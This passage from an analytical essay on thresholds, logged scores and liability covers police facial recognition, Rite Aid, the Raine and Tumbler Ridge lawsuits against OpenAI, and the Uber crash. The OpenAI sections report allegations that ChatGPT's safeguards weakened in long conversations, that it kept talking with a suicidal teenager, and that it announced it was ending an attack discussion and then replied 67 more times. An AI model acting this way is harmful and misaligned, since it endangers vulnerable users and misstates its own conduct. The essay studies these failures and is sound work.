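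The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectorate's findings in November 2026 weakened the case for relying on human review. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, describes investigators who did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some did not look for enough supporting evidence, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed people who should not have been in the database to false matches.

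According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of the inspection, police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Before the short-lived change in 2024, 56% did. The two figures may count matches differently, but they give no sign that the police have become more selective. CaraComp adds that police do not always log their searches, so an innocent suspect may have no record to challenge.

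A better model could have reduced the need for this trade-off. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in one from 2024. The Home Office chose to replace the software with an algorithm from another company, Idemia. In December 2025 it said the new algorithm could run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and it planned to test it in operation early in 2026. Inspectors were still reporting bias that November. Someone will also have to choose a threshold for the new algorithm, and police forces could again ask for a lower one.

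The Home Office promises new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspection findings. The watchdog would be more useful if forces had to tell it their thresholds and any changes to them.

### A published setting for live cameras

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have been more open about their live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. The two forces paid for a test of their software, NEC's NeoFace, and the National Physical Laboratory published the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reports that the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58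 and 0.56, false matches increased, and significantly more of them involved Black people.

The software's default is also 0.6, according to the trade publication ID Tech, so the Met kept the developer's number. Unlike a hospital that never opened the settings page, the Met can defend that choice, because an independent test measured error rates at the default and at lower settings. The same test would be damaging evidence against a force that quietly lowered its threshold to 0.56.

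The rate of false matches also depends on the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory expected one false match per 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. An officer who keeps the tested threshold but expands the watchlist can therefore affect innocent people as much as one who lowers the threshold.

A finding of "no significant difference" also does not prove that a system treats groups equally. When false matches are very rare, a test with about 400 volunteers produces few to compare, so it could miss a real difference. Essex Police, which uses another live system, paused its deployments over possible accuracy and bias problems. Essex Police (2026) describes two studies that both found the system was better at recognising Black men than any other group. Cambridge researchers judged the difference statistically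 significant, but the National Physical Laboratory did not. A force that cites only one of these conclusions would give the public an incomplete account of the evidence.

Officers usually find out whether an alert was right when they stop the person, so results from the street are much better evidence about the Met's alerts than any laboratory test. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a very low false discovery rate of about 0.5%. But nobody stops the people who do not trigger an alert, so the Met cannot count the wanted people its cameras missed. To measure the miss rate, a force has to send volunteers from a test watchlist past the cameras.

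The percentage may not reassure the ten people who were wrongly flagged. A threshold affects how many people officers stop by mistake, but not how officers treat them. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, took the Met to court after its cameras misidentified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

### Amazon's default and Amazon's advice

A public test supported the Met's default threshold, but Amazon itself considered the default in its face-matching service, Rekognition, unsuitable for police. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The ACLU kept the default threshold of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Eleven of them, or 39%, were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.

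The test compared more than 13 million pairs of faces and wrongly matched one in 19 members. That is an alarming error rate per member, but it amounts to one wrongly matched member for every 480,000 or so comparisons. The ACLU's choice of threshold explains part of the result, and the size of the photograph collection explains much of the rest.

Amazon objected that an 80% threshold was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs but not for identifying people with reasonable certainty, and said it advised police to use at least 95%. Soon afterwards it recommended 99%. It also reported finding no false matches in a similar test at 99% with a much larger collection of faces. That result supports its point about false matches but does not show how many genuine matches police would lose at 99%.

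The ACLU replied that it had used the service as Amazon supplied it, and that nothing forced police to do otherwise. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, later told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a confidence threshold. Its system showed officers the five most similar faces, so when a suspect was not in the database, all five were wrong and Amazon's advice to use a 99% threshold had no effect.

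Amazon's recommendation shifts some responsibility to a police force that read it and ignored it. The force knows what it will use the software for, and a family sorting holiday photographs has little reason to want a 99% threshold. But the recommendation also shows that Amazon knew 80% was too low for policing. Amazon could have asked new customers whether they planned to identify suspects and started those customers at 99%, without changing the default for everyone else. As with the tire in *Uniroyal*, a safer design was available. The advice is an even weaker defense if Amazon knows important customers are not following it.

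How much blame shifts therefore depends on facts beyond the two numbers, such as whether the customer saw the advice before its first search and whether Amazon ever checked what police were doing. A police force that deliberately lowered a 99% default would find it much harder to blame Amazon than one that kept an 80% default.

### The scores Rite Aid's staff did not see

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops until 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company. The FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid chose the alert threshold "in consultation with its vendors", and that the alerts on employees' phones generally left out the confidence score. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the face recognition allegations.

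An alert showed the employee the watchlist picture, the shop camera's picture and an instruction. For most people on the watchlist, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct. But according to the complaint, they had no training in comparing faces, and without the score they could not tell a match that barely reached the threshold from a very strong one. In one case, employees called the police on a Black woman after an alert for someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

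Showing the score would not necessarily have solved the problem, since an untrained employee might read 85 as an 85% chance that the match was correct. The FTC's more serious allegation is that Rite Aid could have found a pattern in its own system's scores and raised the threshold, but changed nothing. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. They were also significantly more common for watchlist entries with typically female names, and in shops in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian rather than white.

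The vendors had tried to protect themselves. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and the second's alerts described each match as only "PROBABLE". The FTC cited both as signs that Rite Aid should have asked for test results. It did not sue the vendors in this case, so their part in choosing the threshold went largely unexamined.

Rite Aid also had few records with which to defend itself. Its later system let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", but over about eight months they recorded no outcome for roughly two-thirds of alerts. They still recorded thousands of false alerts, which shows that the system often failed. The error rate can't be calculated from these records, because employees may have been more likely to report an alert that had caused an embarrassing scene. Other errors were obvious from the alerts themselves. In five days, a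 single watchlist picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles.

An internal Rite Aid presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance", and the FTC treated the absence of any others as evidence that the company had not considered the danger to customers. In a summary for other businesses, the FTC said the settlement proposed with the lawsuit would require Rite Aid to stop using face recognition for security for five years. After that, the company would need proof of accuracy before starting any similar system, and would have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe errors were putting customers at risk.

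## Lawsuits and accident reports that turn on logged scores

The FTC faulted Rite Aid for failing to act on a pattern in its own system's scores. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, make a similar argument against OpenAI, whose software scored his ChatGPT messages for signs of self-harm. Victims of a school shooting in Canada are also suing OpenAI, because it had banned the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police. No court has tested the allegations in either dispute. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in 2018 has already led to an official investigation and a criminal conviction.

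### 377 flagged messages

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to the complaint, quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), the company's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored his age. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore had evidence of a crisis, yet its systems never stopped a conversation.

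The other 196 flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold for a flag was fairly low. The parents object to what happened after a flag. They say ChatGPT would not end a conversation about suicide however high a message scored, although it automatically refused requests for the text of copyrighted books.

Under the threshold formula, never ending such a conversation makes sense only if ending it would not help a person who is really in danger. It might not help, since a suicidal teenager could be worse off if his main confidant suddenly stopped replying. But that is no reason to withhold a milder response to a high score, such as an offer to connect him with a trained person.

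### What the amended complaint added

The original complaint already blamed deliberate design choices and a rushed launch. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (October 2025) added the more serious accusation that OpenAI had intentionally removed a safeguard. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching the model that Adam used, OpenAI published new instructions for ChatGPT to give users in distress a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put them in a section about taking extra care. The instructions still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

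The accusation of intent matters most for punitive damages, which California allows only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company generally has to pay them only if a senior manager took part in the misconduct or approved it. A score that no employee read is weak evidence of what senior managers were thinking, but a rewritten policy is better evidence because somebody with authority presumably approved it. Ford's managers similarly discussed the savings from delaying the Pinto's fixes.

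The parents also cite OpenAI's test results. The model handled single requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time, but the rate fell to 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, so it is evidence of a flaw but doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about it before he died. On the day the parents sued, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. The parents call this an admission. To use it as proof that OpenAI knew before Adam's death, they would need internal records showing when the company learned this.

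### From a score to knowledge

A score of 90% is an estimate of how likely a message is to contain self-harm content. If the scores were well calibrated, about 21 or more of the 23 highest-scoring messages did contain it. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines defined such content as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which could include a short story or an essay. Even a message that is certainly about the writer's own suicidal thoughts does not establish that he will act on them soon.

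In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A month earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had guessed that about 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still killed themselves. If both figures are roughly right, that is about one suicide for every 800 people. Those odds easily justify showing all 800 a crisis line number, but they are a much weaker reason to send the police to their homes. Whether OpenAI knew enough to act therefore depends on which action the parents say it should have taken.

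Adam's account contained much more evidence than any one message. The parents allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for signs of escalating distress, and a threshold based on an account's history might have caught what scoring each message separately did not. But the 377 flags were not independent warnings, since a teenager writing a long novel about suicide could set off just as many.

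The rise in flags is also ambiguous. According to the amended complaint, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the flagged share could have stayed near 1%. OpenAI could argue that the flags rose because he was using ChatGPT more. His parents could reply that a boy who writes 20 flagged messages a week needs help more urgently than one who writes two, however many other messages he sends.

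The most damaging score for OpenAI may be the 0% self-harm score that Adam's parents say its moderation software gave a photograph of his preparations, which he uploaded hours before he died. The score helps OpenAI as evidence of what it knew, because the software detected no danger at the most important moment, but it is also evidence of a serious failure in the product. ChatGPT's reply, as the parents quote it, suggests that the chatbot interpreted the picture correctly, and that two parts of the same product therefore reached opposite results.

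It also matters when the software produced these scores. The parents say OpenAI tracked the conversations in real time, but they attribute the 0% to its Moderation API, which outside developers can also run on their own text and images. A score that OpenAI logged in April 2025 would be evidence of information it had at the time, while one generated later from the chat history would show only what it could have found out. OpenAI's own logs should show which kind these are.

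Even if a system logged a score at the time, no one may have seen it. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, but it is unsettled whether a company also counts as knowing a score that is only stored in its database. Negligence law partly avoids this problem by asking what the company should have known. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by making sure nobody read the scores it logged.

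### OpenAI's answer

In November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

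If ChatGPT was reacting to signs of risk, the 100 referrals also help his parents show that the product repeatedly detected those signs. But the referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that it responded, and showing a jury only the 377 flags would be misleading. The argument about earlier risk factors concerns causation. The scores have little bearing on that, because even a perfect record of Adam's distress would not show whether a different response from ChatGPT would have saved him.

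No court appears to have ruled on the Raines' main allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes similar suits still pending in San Francisco on December 1, 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases there.

### A threshold made of words

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's automated tools had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. About a dozen employees reviewed it, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that represents the Raines. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police. The company banned the account, but she opened another.

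OpenAI said that the account had not met its standard for telling the police, which *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Human reviewers applied this written rule using their own judgment. Software may have used a score to flag the account for them, but the rule contained no number, and no one has reported that the reviewers scored the account.

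The rule still worked as a threshold, so it could produce both false alarms and missed threats. OpenAI described the harm of false alarms when it told a Canadian newspaper that referring users to the police too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. A numerical threshold would have required the company to decide how many needless police visits it would accept to prevent one attack. With a word like "credible", two reviewers could agree that an attack had a 1% chance of happening and still disagree about whether to report it.

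The word "imminent" in the rule caused a different problem, because the attack came almost eight months after the June review and was not imminent in the ordinary sense at that time. The reviewers who wanted to call the police may have been right about the danger, and the leaders who overruled them may still have applied the rule correctly. In that case the fault was in the rule, which excluded people who were dangerous but not yet ready to act.

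### How the standard changed

About two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had made its criteria "more flexible" to allow for users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, a means and a time. The company said that under the new protocol it would report the account it had banned in June. *Our commitment to community safety*, a later public statement by OpenAI, says that staff assess serious cases using "structured criteria" and still describes the test for telling the police as an "imminent and credible risk". OpenAI has therefore kept the main words of the test but now requires less evidence to meet it, and without a numerical threshold readers can't see how much less.

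The date of the change is also unclear. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the letter describes work with experts "over the past several months", so OpenAI may have loosened the criteria before the attack. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because Rule 407 covers only changes made after the shooting. If OpenAI loosened the criteria earlier, the plaintiffs can ask why it never rechecked the accounts it had already flagged. Canada's AI minister asked for such a check in March, telling Altman to reassess every message flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

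### The claims and the duty to warn

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on September 21, 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the filing's claim that one call "could have prevented the tragedy". The province also alleges that OpenAI "assumed the risk" of whatever followed. Survivors who sued earlier that month allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). With these phrases, both sets of plaintiffs present the June review as a documented decision to accept the risk.

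British Columbia is suing OpenAI to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a new school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) lists eight claims. The first and most important is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. Others are that it supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse, and that ChatGPT's design was defective.

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from a third person. The province relies on an exception from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman the therapist could easily have identified. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man, but nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim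 in such cases. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a young offender after he threatened to kill an unspecified child.

On December 7, OpenAI moved to dismiss the suits, arguing that it has no such duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is not like a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". OpenAI had already argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, it similarly argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

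The comparison with therapists is a weakness in the province's case. A therapist knows the patient and has training in judging threats, while OpenAI had a user's messages and perhaps a false name. The logs also seem to fit *Thompson* better than *Tarasoff*. By May 2025 the shooter had discussed attacks on real places, but the places reported so far are in a different province from the school. On the other hand, people at OpenAI had read the messages, and they could have called the police without knowing a victim's name. If the province is right, some of them had recommended a referral.

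The province also argues that OpenAI publicly promised to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. People who volunteer to protect others can be liable if they do it badly, though usually only if they made the danger worse or somebody relied on them. If this claim succeeds, a company with a written reporting rule could face a liability that a company with no rule avoids. Courts could reduce the incentive to go without a rule by also holding companies responsible for not having one.

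OpenAI tried to keep the chat logs sealed, citing the police investigation and privacy laws, but a judge ordered the release of most of the disputed filings on December 3, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). They became public five days later in one of 41 pending suits. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) describes an exchange in which ChatGPT refused to discuss an attack and said it was ending the conversation, but generated 67 more replies in the same thread when the user persisted. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As in the Raine case, such figures help both sides, but neither side's count measures how serious the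 remaining replies were.

### The second in which Uber's car waited

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did:

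| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was likely, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow down |

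Uber had programmed the delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried about false alarms. An early version of the software might brake violently for a hazard that was not there, and a driver behind might then hit the car. During the one-second delay, the software checked the hazard while the safety driver had a chance to take over. The delay was a threshold in time instead of confidence, since the car would brake hard only if the software still detected a danger when the second was up.

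Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If a crash was unavoidable within those limits, the software would only alert the driver and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

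The delay was probably not the main cause of the crash. When it began, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 43 miles per hour. Even if full braking had begun instantly, the car would have needed about 26 metres to stop at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, so by a rough calculation it would still have hit her at about 17 miles per hour. With Uber's limit on how fast the braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 35. The actual speed was 39. The bigger failure came earlier, when the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and discarded its record of her movements each time, so it never correctly predicted her path. It had not been designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

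The delay is harder to defend for the alert than for emergency braking. The alert should have had a much lower threshold, because a false alarm only annoys the driver, while a needless emergency stop can injure someone. Uber's software delayed both by the same one second. An earlier alert might not have saved Herzberg, since people need time to react, but delaying it had little benefit.

### What happened to Uber and its driver

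The safety board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation seemed to work. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The board said Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

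Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. Arizona suspended Uber's testing in the state. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

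Vasquez's case looks like Elish's moral crumple zone, but she had some control. The board found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. Vasquez failed at the one task Uber assigned her, but it was one that people are known to do badly, and Uber gave her too little support.

The board also published its detailed record of the delay eight months after prosecutors announced their decision about charging Uber, too late to affect it. The family could not have relied on the board's conclusions in a civil trial either, because federal law bars the use of those conclusions in suits for damages.

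### Comparing the cases

| | Raine | Tumbler Ridge | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the setting | OpenAI | OpenAI | Uber |
| Who knew of the danger | Disputed; the scores do not show that anyone read them | Reviewers read the messages; the parties dispute what OpenAI had to do | Uber knew about the delay; the car did not warn the driver when it began |
| What records exist | Chats, scores and dated policies | Chats, the June ban and a written standard | Sensor data, software timings and video of the driver |
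| Consequences so far | A pending suit | 41 pending suits, an apology from Altman and looser reporting criteria | A settlement for Uber and probation for the driver |

In all three cases, the same company developed and deployed the system, so they provide little evidence of how a court would divide blame between a software company and a hospital that changed the software's default threshold. They are more useful for understanding how blame is divided between a company and an individual, though in the only finished case the individual's carelessness was easy to prove.

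The two OpenAI disputes also suggest that human review can increase a company's legal risk. The Raines have to argue that scores in a database amounted to knowledge, or that OpenAI should have looked at them. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to employees who read the messages and argued about them. But human review is also the best way to find out whether a high score reflects a real emergency, so a rule that punished only companies that reviewed messages would make users less safe.

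In the Uber case, the software log and the in-car video were both precise to a fraction of a second. The log recorded a delay that the company had designed, probably with many people involved. The only person prosecuted was the woman who was recognisable in the video, looking away from the road.
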